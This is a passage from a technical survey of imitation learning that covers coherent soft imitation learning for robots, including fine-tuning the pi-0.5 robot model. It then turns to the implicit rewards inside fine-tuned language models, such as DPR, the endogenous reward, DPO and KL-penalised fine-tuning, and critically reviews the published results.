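| Cloning | 1.237 | 0.002 |
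| IQ-Learn | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1.131 | 0.036 |
| GAIL | 1.237 | 0.043 |
| Reward from a classifier | 1.237 | 0.044 |
| CSIL | 1.237 | 0.044 |

Without wind, nearly all the methods match the expert exactly. Gusts push the agent into states that the demonstrations don't cover. The clone is almost useless there, while CSIL keeps about 85% of the expert's return. But a simple reward that separates demonstrated from undemonstrated state-action pairs works just as well. On a second grid, where episodes can start anywhere, the demonstrations cover more states and cloning does much better under wind, scoring 0.086 against 0.107 for CSIL and 0.123 for the expert.

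On standard simulated walking tasks, CSIL roughly matched the best existing method, except on Humanoid, which has 376 state variables. Cloning did poorly there even with all 200 available demonstrations, and CSIL could not make up for it. Watson and colleagues point out that the Humanoid robot receives a return of about 5,000 for standing and about 9,000 for walking. IQ-Learn's earlier score of 5,227, which was close to its own expert's, may therefore reflect little more than standing.

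CSIL's advantage was clearest on tasks with a simulated robot hand, which has a 27-dimensional action space. The adversarial methods performed poorly on these tasks, while CSIL matched or improved on the cloned policy it started from. CSIL also learned faster than a reinforcement learning algorithm that had both the demonstrations and the true reward.

The results were weak when the robot learned from a fixed set of other agents' recordings instead of practising. With few demonstrations, no method solved the tasks. Watson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of overlap between the demonstrations and the other recordings. Without that overlap, the robot rarely sees a state where the coherent reward is informative. Yue and colleagues later found a similar pattern. With one expert demonstration of Ant and 1,000 recordings of random behaviour, CSIL scored 2.8, on a scale where the expert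 scores roughly 100. With 1,000 recordings of mixed medium and expert quality instead, it scored 100.5. Their own method scored 57.1 with the random recordings and 123.9 with the mixed ones.

### Fine-tuning a large robot model

Scherer and colleagues applied CSIL to pi-0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has billions of parameters and turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. They first trained it on 200 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks. For five of the tasks, the program MimicGen generated the demonstrations from ten source recordings.

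Reinforcement learning on the whole model would be too expensive, so they froze it and trained a much smaller policy alongside it. Every ten steps, pi-0.5 predicts the next ten actions. The small policy has its own image encoder and predicts a full action at every step, and the robot executes the average:

executed action = ½ (pi-0.5's action + small policy's action)

The usual alternative to averaging is a residual policy, which learns a correction to add to the large model's action. Averaging suits the coherent reward because the small policy can clone the expert's actions directly, whereas a residual policy has to clone the difference between the expert's actions and the large model's. Averaging also limits how much the small policy can change the executed action. If actions range from −1 to 1 and pi-0.5 outputs 1, the average lies between 0 and 1, so the small policy can stop a wrong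 movement but cannot reverse it.

They also modernised the algorithm and called the result CSIL++. In the original, network weights grew so large during training that learning slowed. Normalising the critic's layers and weights prevented this and made it practical to update the critic four times per step. They simplified how the algorithm handles successful endings by subtracting the highest reward found in the demonstrations and clipping anything above it.

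The comparison covered several methods that learn from sparse rewards, which depend only on success. ResFit trains a residual policy on top of a frozen model. XQC is the reinforcement learning algorithm on which Scherer and colleagues based their improvements, here with a reward of −1 per step until success. These are median success rates over five random seeds, after up to about 500,000 steps of practice:

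| Task | pi-0.5 | pi-0.5 with 2,000 demonstrations | CSIL++ (averaged) | ResFit | XQC (averaged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | not tested | 96% | 96% | 82% |
| Coffee | 78% | 90% | 98% | 100% | 5% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 76% | 80% | 94% | 10% |
| Threading | 14% | 2% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 54% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 12% |

The most striking gain is on Threading, where the robot must pass a needle through a hole. The original model approached the hole along very different paths and often missed. The fine-tuned policy learned to line the needle up first. On Nut Assembly, CSIL++ barely improved on the original model, but the methods with sparse rewards lost the ability the model already had. Scherer and colleagues report that CSIL++ was the only method with no initial drop in performance on any task.

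According to the abstract, five of the six tasks reached 90% or more, but in the results table only four did. On one of those four, Hammer Cleanup, the model started at 98%. ResFit was clearly better on Mug Cleanup and slightly better on Coffee. Its results on Threading varied widely, with a median of 0% and an upper quartile of 96%.

The averaged design was not always better than the residual one. A residual version of CSIL++ reached 94% on Threading but made no progress on Coffee or Mug Cleanup. For XQC, the residual version did better than the averaged one on Coffee and Threading, but it still did poorly on both.

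#### The real robot

In the physical test, a robot arm used a rounded tip to push a cube along a marked track, and the cube easily slips off the tip. CSIL++ reached nearly perfect success within 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of interaction. When pi-0.5 instead received 50,000 additional steps of human demonstrations, it succeeded about half the time. With 25 trials per evaluation, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test covered only one task.

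Quick reactions also help in this task. The small policy responds to every camera image, 30 times a second, while pi-0.5 commits to a chunk of actions at a time. Part of the improvement may come from faster reactions rather than practice, and the comparison with extra demonstrations can't separate the two.

The simulated comparison with extra demonstrations has a different weakness. MimicGen generated the 2,000 demonstrations per task, so they probably varied less than 2,000 human recordings would have. On Threading, the extra demonstrations reduced pi-0.5's success from 14% to 2%, which suggests a problem with the data or the training.

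### How much the learned reward explains

Scherer and colleagues argue that a dense reward, which gives feedback at every step, makes fine-tuning more efficient than a sparse one. Their closest comparison is with XQC, which uses the same network sizes and pretraining settings as CSIL++. But XQC differs in both the reward and the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, so either or both could have caused XQC's collapse. ResFit's results show that a sparse reward is sometimes enough.

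CSIL++ also needs task feedback, because its episodes end on success and a person or system has to recognise that success. All its rewards are negative, so ending an episode is valuable because it avoids further negative rewards. The coherent reward guides the policy before it succeeds, which should matter most when success is rare, as it was on Threading.

The quality of that guidance depends on the clone. Watson and colleagues found that CSIL can solve hard tasks from a single demonstration, even when the clone itself performs badly. But when the clone still failed with plenty of demonstrations, as it did in fitting the square nut from camera images, CSIL failed too. The researchers could not predict which clones would provide a useful reward.

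The reward also reinforces the expert's bad habits. If people hesitated before inserting the needle, the clone assigns high probability to staying still at that point, so staying still earns one of the highest available rewards. The pressure to finish quickly counteracts this, but it may not be enough to overcome it. A reward for success alone would not favor hesitation.

### Other remedies for unlearning

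Yue and colleagues keep GAIL and give it a discriminator that fits the pretrained policy from the start. Their method, OLLIE, uses the expert's demonstrations together with a larger set of imperfect recordings. Let ρ_E be the expert's occupancy measure and ρ_O that of all the recordings combined. OLLIE looks for the occupancy measure ρ\* that is closest to the expert's in reverse KL divergence. It does so by maximising

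E_ρ[ln(ρ_E/ρ_O)] − KL(ρ‖ρ_O)

subject to the flow constraints. The terms in ρ_O cancel, so this has the same solution as minimising KL(ρ‖ρ_E) directly, but it lets the learner use the imperfect recordings to learn about the transitions. Solving it gives a weight y = ρ\*/ρ_O for each state-action pair. Cloning all the recordings with these weights produces the policy, and the best discriminator for that policy is

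D = ρ\*/(ρ\* + ρ_E) = 1/(1 + (ρ_E/ρ_O)/y).

OLLIE has already estimated both ρ_E/ρ_O and y, so the discriminator needs no extra training. For the clone that swerves 5% of the time and never climbs, a matching discriminator gives a reward of 0.93 for keeping to the road and 0 for everything else. An untrained one would give about 0.69 for every action, plus random errors.

In Yue and colleagues' experiments, OLLIE avoided the initial fall in performance and often reached the expert's level within ten episodes of practice. However, the discriminator fits the policy only as well as the policy network reproduces ρ\*. After the start, OLLIE is ordinary GAIL, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits GAIL's instability and need for practice.

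A second approach keeps the sparse reward and controls how far the policy can move from the cloned one. *From Prior to Pro* (Sun and Song, 2026) does this with DICE-RL, which starts from a frozen clone that turns random noise into a chunk of actions, so different noise gives different proposals. A small network takes the state and the noise and adds a correction. Training this network raises the critic's estimate for the corrected chunk and penalises the squared size of the correction. When the robot acts, it generates several corrected chunks and executes the one with the highest estimate.

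The penalty would also suppress useful corrections, so DICE-RL lifts it when the critic rates the corrected action at least as highly as the original and the critic's estimate is slightly below the return the robot has recorded from that state. If the recorded return is 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 leaves the penalty in place, because the critic may be overestimating.

On Tool Hang, a long assembly task, DICE-RL raised the success rate of a cloned policy trained on 50 demonstrations from 45% to over 90% in about 2,000 episodes. ResFit did well on the easier tasks but collapsed on the long ones, which Sun and Song attribute to its lack of a strong penalty. DICE-RL also learned to insert a gear with a tolerance of about 1 mm, screw in a light bulb and thread a belt around two pulleys on a real robot. In those tests, a person watched each attempt, reset the scene and recorded success or failure.

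DICE-RL learned hard tasks steadily from a reward for success alone, which weakens the case that a policy needs a dense reward to avoid unlearning. Scherer and colleagues agree that DICE-RL doesn't unlearn, but say that CSIL++ appears to need less practice. They did not run DICE-RL themselves, and their comparison uses results from separate papers with different starting models and numbers of demonstrations.

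The clone that imitates best may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. When Sun and Song fine-tuned clones from different stages of training, those from the middle improved most. Early clones failed in many different ways, which made their failures harder to correct. Late clones failed more consistently, but they also produced good actions less often, so reinforcement learning had fewer good actions to reinforce.

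## Language models: the reward inside a supervised model

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning for language models. Developers train a pretrained model further on example responses, maximising the log-probability of each token given the text before it. If a cloned robot policy contains a reward, a fine-tuned language model should contain one too, and in 2025 several groups extracted this reward and trained on it. The mathematics is simpler for text than for robots, but working with text also removes one of the main reasons to practise.

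### A tree of prefixes

As before, the state is the text so far, or prefix, and each action appends one token. Because the text only grows, no prefix recurs, and exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each one. The states therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and complete responses at the leaves. Responses end, so we can set γ = 1 and weight every token equally.

In this tree, ρ(s,a) is the probability that the model writes the prefix s and then the token a. When a ends the response, ρ(s,a) is the probability of the complete response. So for text, the occupancy measure determines the distribution over whole trajectories, although it does not in general.

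The car could climb out of the ditch, so its behaviour there affected how much time it spent on the road. A language model that has written a wrong word can correct itself in later text, but it can't return to the prefix before the error. What it does after departing from the expert's texts therefore never affects how often it produces those texts. In text, the model's choices at prefixes the expert also reaches determine the state term, which the cloning loss left undetermined in the driving example.

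Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason practice added little to task performance in their experiments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, also doubt that the usual argument for practice, that it teaches recovery from mistakes, applies to a model that can't backtrack. Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon's SequenceMatch adds a token that lets the model take back an earlier choice, which gives it a way to recover from mistakes.

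### From token probabilities to total reward

Suppose the expert is soft-optimal at temperature α with baseline p. With γ = 1 and known transitions, the inverted policy formula for each token is

α ln(π(aₜ|sₜ)/p(aₜ|sₜ)) = r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Now add this up over a complete response y to a prompt x. Every intermediate value appears once with each sign, and V is zero after the last token, so

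α ln(π(y|x)/p(y|x)) = Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) − V(x).

The constant V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The difference in their summed log-ratios equals the difference in their total reward.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. The expert writes "Paris" or "Lyon", and after "Lyon" it either stops or adds a correction. The true reward arrives only at the end and is 2 for the right answer, 1 for a corrected answer and 0 for a wrong answer left uncorrected. With α = 1 and a baseline that gives each choice probability ½, V(x) is 1.53.

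| Response | Probability | Log-ratio of first word | Log-ratio of the rest | Sum | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris. | 79.9% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 2 |
| Lyon, no, Paris. | 14.7% | −0.91 | 0.38 | −0.53 | 1 |
| Lyon. | 5.4% | −0.91 | −0.62 | −1.53 | 0 |

Each sum is the total reward minus 1.53. The log-ratio also moves the penalty to the word that caused the loss. "Lyon" immediately lowers the sum by 0.91, and the correction raises it by only 0.38.

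### Fine-tuning as inverse soft Q-learning

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and turns the logits f(s,a) into probabilities proportional to exp f(s,a). A soft-optimal policy with a uniform baseline has the same form, with Q in place of f. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of IQ-Learn. The proof applies the earlier observation that IQ-Learn without its reward penalty is behaviour cloning to text. This holds because the state values cancel along each demonstration, leaving only the log-probability of its tokens in the objective.

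The proof requires γ = 1, a value of zero at the end of the response, and no penalty on the reward. The result can be interpreted as the reward behind the demonstrations only if the expert is also soft-optimal. The missing penalty matters because, without one, inverse reinforcement learning amounts to matching the sampled occupancy measure exactly, which Ho and Ermon rejected because it overfits a finite sample.

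It also leaves the reward undetermined, because a policy does not determine V. Adding the same number to every logit at one prefix changes no probabilities, but it changes the reward for the token that led to that prefix. *LC-ERD* (2026) equates the logits with the optimal Q-function on the grounds that the two problems have the same set of solutions, but that set also contains all the shifted versions of the logits.

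Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most the error in the occupancy measure divided by a constant μ, which measures how strongly the penalty curves. Without a penalty, no such μ exists, so the guarantee does not cover the reward inside an ordinary fine-tuned model.

#### An earlier version with the penalty

Wulfmeier and colleagues had already written IQ-Learn for text as ordinary fine-tuning plus a penalty. Their loss, averaged over the demonstrations, is

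λ[V(s) + ln π(a|s) − γV(s′)]² − ln π(a|s).

The expression in brackets is the implied reward, scaled by the temperature. At λ = 0 the method is plain fine-tuning. A positive λ links the values of successive prefixes, which leaves the logits much less free to vary. On summarisation, translation and school mathematics, the method did slightly better than plain fine-tuning and gave more varied responses.

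They then had models respond to a validation set and measured the rank correlation between each response's implied reward and its quality. For summaries scored by word overlap with a reference, the correlation was 0.64 with the penalty and −0.05 without it. For translations it was 0.43 against −0.05, and for mathematics 0.17 against 0.04 at best.

This result is a limited warning against reading a reward directly off a fine-tuned model. The correlations are computed across different prompts, and the total implied reward includes V(x), which plain fine-tuning does not determine. A reward could therefore fail this test and still correctly rank responses to the same prompt. The penalised models in the comparison had also trained partly on their own samples, so they had seen poor responses as well as good ones.

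### Rewarding what fine-tuning was learning

Li, Vu and colleagues could have used ln π as the reward, since it is a shaped version of the true one. But a log-probability is never positive, so each extra token costs something and the model learns to stop early. They therefore subtract the log-probability under a copy of the same model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s,a) = ln π_SFT(a|s) − ln π_half(a|s)

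This is the coherent reward with α = 1 and the half-trained model as the baseline policy. A token earns a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE (DPR), has these steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the demonstrations, save the halfway copy and freeze both models.
2. Start a new policy from the fine-tuned model and let it write responses to the same prompts.
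3. For each token, add up r̂ from that token to the end of the response. Call the total Gₜ.
4. Adjust the policy along Σₜ Gₜ ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ), which raises the probability of tokens with high totals, and return to step 2.

Li, Vu and colleagues tested DPR on four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 prompts with responses. GPT-4o compared each new model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from, so 50% means no improvement. These are the win rates on the AlpacaEval prompts. SPIN and GSIL are earlier methods that also combine the demonstrations with the model's own responses.

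| Model | SPIN | GSIL | Same reward, paid only at the end | DPR | DPR without the halfway baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.2% | 58.1% | 57.9% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.3% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3% | 59.2% | 46.6% | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.6% | 60.3% | 65.6% | 66.7% | 50.6% |

On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, DPR gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points over fine-tuning.

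Li, Vu and colleagues credit much of the gain to dense rewards, which indicate which tokens were good. In one example, they changed a correct pay calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. But giving the same total reward at the end produces the same average gradient. It only adds noise, because each token is then also credited with the rewards for earlier tokens, which it can't affect. That noise may still matter, as the Mistral results suggest.

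Putting the state values V back into the reward lowered win rates by about 2 to 9 points, which is consistent with the idea that plain fine-tuning leaves these values largely arbitrary.

Subtracting the baseline may also have reversed the length bias. The average of r̂ over the fine-tuned model's own choices is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer responses get a slight advantage. Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, and these win rates are not corrected for length.

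### Scoring responses by their probability

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, keep the values and take the reward directly from the logits:

r(s,a) = f(s,a) − V(s′)

They call this the endogenous reward and argue that any model trained to predict the next token contains it, even one that has only been pretrained. At α = 1, its total over a response is ln π(y|x) + V(x), so the more probable of two responses to the same prompt has the higher total reward.

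*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists near-optimal demonstrations among the assumptions. This assumption is plausible for carefully written responses but much less so for pretraining text, where writers have many different aims and a common misconception can be more probable than the truth.

In their experiments, Li, Xu and colleagues instead discount the rewards before adding them up, multiplying each successive token's reward by a further factor of 0.95 (0.93 with a small minimum weight on one benchmark). With 0.95, the fiftieth token has a weight of 0.08, and the weights in a whole response add up to no more than 20. This presumably limits the bias towards short responses, but the values no longer cancel, so the arbitrary part of the logits affects the score. Li, Vu and colleagues tried similar discounts with DPR and got their best results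 without discounting.

On RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four specially trained reward models scored 70.1%, and asking the same Qwen model whether each answer was correct scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward's accuracy varied widely by category, from 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat to 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give about 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained on preference data, so the result doesn't show what next-token prediction alone would provide.

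Sun and van der Schaar say one reason to train a separate reward model is that only a reward model makes it possible to filter a model's outputs. The RM-Bench result suggests that a policy's own probabilities can sometimes be used for this too.

#### Training on the endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, using a frozen copy of the same model to compute the reward. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%, and the smallest was on AIME 2024, from 19.0% to 20.4%. In their example, the original model's response turns into Python code, while the trained model gives a short solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from tidier responses rather than better reasoning.

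Their explanation is that reinforcement learning removes compounding error. Let ε be the largest difference between the expert's and the clone's log-probabilities for any token at any prefix, including prefixes absent from the training data. They prove upper bounds of order H²ε on the clone's loss and order Hε on the loss of a policy that maximises the endogenous reward. A related bound on how well the reward predicts preferences is uninformative for 1,000-token responses unless ε is below 0.002.

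The theorem also compares policies that have different objectives. It assumes that the expert maximises reward plus entropy, while the retrained policy maximises reward alone, and it evaluates every policy on reward alone. In the example about Paris, the expert's average reward is 1.75. A perfect clone has ε = 0 and the same average. Maximising the clone's own reward gives a policy that always answers "Paris" and earns 2. Because the perfect clone had no compounding error to remove, the improvement came entirely from dropping the expert's randomness.

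Li, Xu and colleagues point out that a second round would achieve nothing, because the retrained policy is already optimal for the reward it contains. This holds if the first round reaches the optimum. If a penalty keeps the first round from reaching it, another round could move the policy further in the same direction.

### The same log-ratio in preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, uses the same identity with a different kind of data. For each prompt, people or another model mark one response y⁺ as better than another, y⁻. DPO models the probability of that choice as σ(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)), where R is the total reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Replacing each R by its log-ratio makes V(x) cancel, so training maximises

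ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

The policy learns directly from the preferences, with no separate reward model. The reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model, is also the baseline for the log-ratio. The algebra is the same as in DPR, but the preferences provide information that the demonstrations did not.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, place fine-tuning and DPO in one framework. They start from occupancy matching and replace the usual entropy term with a KL penalty for leaving the pretrained model. With total variation as the distance, they recover ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This step uses the conjugate function f\*(t) = t. For total variation, that formula is correct only for t between −½ and ½, but fine-tuning doesn't limit its implicit reward to that range. If f\*(t) = t everywhere, the distance is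 zero for identical occupancy measures and infinite otherwise, so the objective is again exact matching, in agreement with *Beyond Imitation*.

In their derivation the pretrained model appears only as a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient and nothing keeps the fine-tuned model close to it. They suggest using a lower learning rate to keep it close. For Mistral-7B they cut the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ during fine-tuning, then applied DPO as before. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. The lower rate did not always help. With SimPO, a relative of DPO, the same model fell from 22.6% to 14.9% on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Anyone who thinks fine-tuning damages pretrained models would also expect smaller steps to give better results, whatever they believe about implicit rewards.

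Wang and colleagues also test whether V, computed from the logits, measures how promising a partial solution is. They find that V ranks the same steps of mathematical solutions similarly across different models, and almost identically across four models fine-tuned from one base on separate parts of a dataset. But those four inherited the same arbitrary offsets in their logits, so their rankings could agree even if V were unrelated to quality. A direct test would compare V with how often each partial solution leads to a correct answer.

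### A different "reward" in the training gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, also find a reward in supervised fine-tuning, but it is a different object. They rewrite the gradient for a demonstration y\* as an average over the model's own responses:

∇ln π(y\*|x) = E_{y∼π}[ (1(y = y\*)/π(y|x)) ∇ln π(y|x) ]

This looks like reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π(y\*|x) for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. If the model gives the demonstration a probability of 1%, the reward for reproducing it is 100. This reward describes a training step, changes as the model changes, and is zero for every new response, whereas the log-ratio comes from a finished model and can score any text.

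Wu and colleagues blame the inverse probability for unstable training and poor generalisation. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which they treat as a constant. The effect is easiest to see in how strongly a step pushes up the correct token's logit:

| Probability of the correct token | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|
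| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The ordinary push never exceeds 1, so the inverse probability doesn't by itself make the logit updates explode. DFT shifts the emphasis by giving almost no weight to tokens the model assigns low probability and strengthening choices it already tended to make.

DFT seems to work well when the pretrained model can already do much of the task. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 21.3% before training, 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% after DFT. DFT works less well for teaching new facts. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Average accuracy rose from 31.4% to 33.4% with ordinary fine-tuning but fell to 29.2% with DFT. Adding a small KL penalty to DFT, to keep the model close to the pretrained one, raised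 accuracy to 42.0%. According to Zhu and colleagues, DFT alone failed because the model drifted as training concentrated on an ever smaller part of the data. With 100,000 questions, accuracy was 38.1% with DFT and 35.7% with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Where an improvement could come from

A reward computed from a model contains nothing that the model and its training did not already contain, so it isn't obvious why training on it should help. Swamy and colleagues put the objection in terms of information theory: passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the policy cannot create any. They prove that if the possible rewards are exactly the summed log-probabilities of the possible policies, then learning a reward from preferences and optimising it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly. The last step of the argument is short. With reward ln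 π̂(y|x) and an entropy bonus of strength 1, the learner maximises

E_{y∼π}[ln π̂(y|x) − ln π(y|x)] = −KL(π‖π̂),

and the best policy is π̂ itself. This is the text version of the earlier result that a clone is already optimal for its coherent reward at the original temperature. Any improvement has to come from changing something else.

#### Sharpening

Li, Xu and colleagues changed the temperature. If the reward is ln π̂ and the penalty for leaving π̂ has strength β, the best policy is proportional to π̂^(1 + 1/β). Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes likely responses likelier, an effect known as sharpening. They set β to 0.01, which gives a power of 101. At the optimum, a response preferred by 51% to 49% would get 98%. (Their discounting changes the details, and real training stops well short of the optimum.)

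Sharpening adds no information, but it can still improve performance, much as a chess program plays better after searching without learning anything new about the rules. The scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any extra training show how much room there is for this. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the model scored 63.0% in Li, Xu and colleagues' evaluation, which sampled at temperature 0.6, and 40.1% in Wu and colleagues', which sampled at 1.0. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but the lower temperature probably explains much of the gap, because it favors answers to which the model already assigns high probability. DFT's gains at temperature 1.0 may also come from sharpening.

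Sharpening helps only if the most probable response is a good one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, spread evenly over ten wordings, and a wrong answer the other 40%, always in the same wording. The wrong response has probability 40% and each right one only 6%, so full sharpening makes the model wrong every time. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model may reward its own errors and biases, and they suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

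#### The halfway model as a second source

Sharpening explains DPR less well. Li, Vu and colleagues varied the sampling temperature for both DPR and the fine-tuned model. If DPR only made the model more decisive, its advantage should have been largest at high temperatures, but it was slightly smaller at temperature 1 than at lower ones.

DPR also uses a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning, and the difference between the two models shows which way fine-tuning was moving. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the fine-tuned model, the best policy is proportional to π_SFT(π_SFT/π_half)^(1/β). Suppose that, in a choice between two tokens, one had probability 60% at the halfway point and 70% at the end. At β = 1, its probability rises to 78%. A token that went from 10% to 20% rises to 36%, even though the fine-tuned model still prefers the alternative. DPR extrapolates the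 training run, whereas sharpening the fine-tuned model would have lowered that token's probability below 20%.

This account fits the finding that DPR worked best with a baseline from around the middle of fine-tuning. A very late baseline is almost identical to the final model, which leaves little difference to extrapolate, and a very early one makes the rewards large and noisy. The KL penalty in these experiments had a weight of only 0.00001, so the small learning rate and limited training were probably what kept the policy from extrapolating too far. The experiments don't show whether longer or stronger supervised fine-tuning on the same data would have given the same benefit.

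#### Practice and simpler rewards

Training on the model's own responses might help for other reasons. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* reports that methods that sample from the current model and actively lower the probability of some responses outperform offline methods. Those experiments used preference labels, which add outside information.

Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation for the success of reinforcement learning from preferences. In many tasks, such as sudoku, it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. A simple reward model can then be learned from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that this two-stage training needs less data than fitting the policy directly. But a log-ratio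 between two language models is as complicated as the models themselves, so DPR and the endogenous reward do not have this advantage.

### When the log-ratio comes from a teacher

The objection does not apply if the reward comes from another source. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies rewards based on the probability that a model assigns to a reference answer after writing out its own reasoning. The model computes the score, but the reference answer is outside information. Such a reward can still provide almost no learning signal if it is the probability itself and that probability starts near zero.

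On-policy distillation gets its outside information from a stronger model. A student model writes responses, and a teacher π_T evaluates every token the student chose. The reward for a token is

ln π_T(a|s) − ln π(a|s),

where π is the student. This is a log-ratio with the student itself as the baseline. Its average over the student's responses is −KL(π‖π_T), the reverse divergence between whole responses, so the best student is a copy of the teacher.

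The method resembles DAgger because the teacher gives feedback at prefixes that the student reaches. If the student writes "Lyon", it can't delete the word, but a teacher that usually corrects such mistakes will reward a correction. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses would rarely train the student on that situation, since a good teacher seldom writes "Lyon".

Li, Xu and colleagues suggest a variant that trains the student on the teacher's endogenous reward. Without the term −ln π, the optimal student is a sharpened version of the teacher, which always gives the teacher's most probable response, rather than a copy. They propose this as a way for small models to learn a larger model's judgement instead of its surface style, but they report no experiment on it. The student would gain information from the teacher, but it would also inherit any mistakes that the teacher makes more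 often than it gets the answer right.

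## The cloned policy as an anchor during fine-tuning

A teacher supplies information that a clone's own log-ratio lacks. So does an external reward, such as a check that the robot finished its task or a model of which answers people prefer. During fine-tuning, a clone can have up to three roles:

- It can supply the initial weights. The learner starts out acting like the clone, but the objective doesn't mention the clone, so a learner that reached the optimum would generally keep no trace of it.
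- It can supply a reward, through the log-ratio.
- It can serve as the reference policy. An external reward then defines what is good, and a KL penalty makes the learner give up some reward to move away from the clone, for as long as training lasts.

CSIL uses one clone in all three roles. Preference training of language models usually uses the same fine-tuned model for the initial weights and the reference policy, so these two roles are easy to confuse.

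### The clone as a prior

Let π₀ be the reference policy and r(y) the external reward for a whole response y. The learner maximises E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀), and the soft optimum is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is Bayes' rule. The clone is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and π\* is the posterior. As before, the objective equals −β KL(π‖π\*) plus a constant, so training amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution until it is close.

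Suppose a clone can give four responses to a prompt:

| Response | Reward | Clone | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 68.3% | 3.8% |
| B | 1 | 9.9% | 20.4% | 3.1% |
| C | 5 | 0.1% | 11.3% | 93.1% |
| D | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering β strengthens the evidence from the reward. Response D has by far the highest reward and never appears, because zero times any number is zero. The reverse KL penalty for giving it any probability at all would be infinite. A language model's probabilities never reach exactly zero, but a similar limit applies: making an event of probability q certain costs ln(1/q), which is 13.8 nats for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

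Hard rules fit the same scheme. To stop a model from swearing, we can multiply the clone's probability by 0 for any text that contains a curse word and by 1 for all other text, then rescale. (Korbak and colleagues print the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round.)

Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning works because it keeps the policy close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. But an explicit penalty may not be essential in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. It yields a higher training reward but no higher true reward.

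Korbak and colleagues also note that reward tends to rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the clone, a pattern their account doesn't yet explain. If the rewards of the clone's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, multiplying their probabilities by exp(r/β) shifts the whole curve up by σ²/β, and the divergence is σ²/(2β²). The gain in reward is therefore σ√(2 KL). This would explain the pattern if training roughly passes through the optimal policies for decreasing values of β.

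*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the Bayesian result for an agent's whole trajectories. The short proof assumes the agent can choose any distribution over trajectories. This holds for text but not in a random environment, where a posterior over trajectories has the same flaw as Ziebart's earlier trajectory formula.

### Coverage

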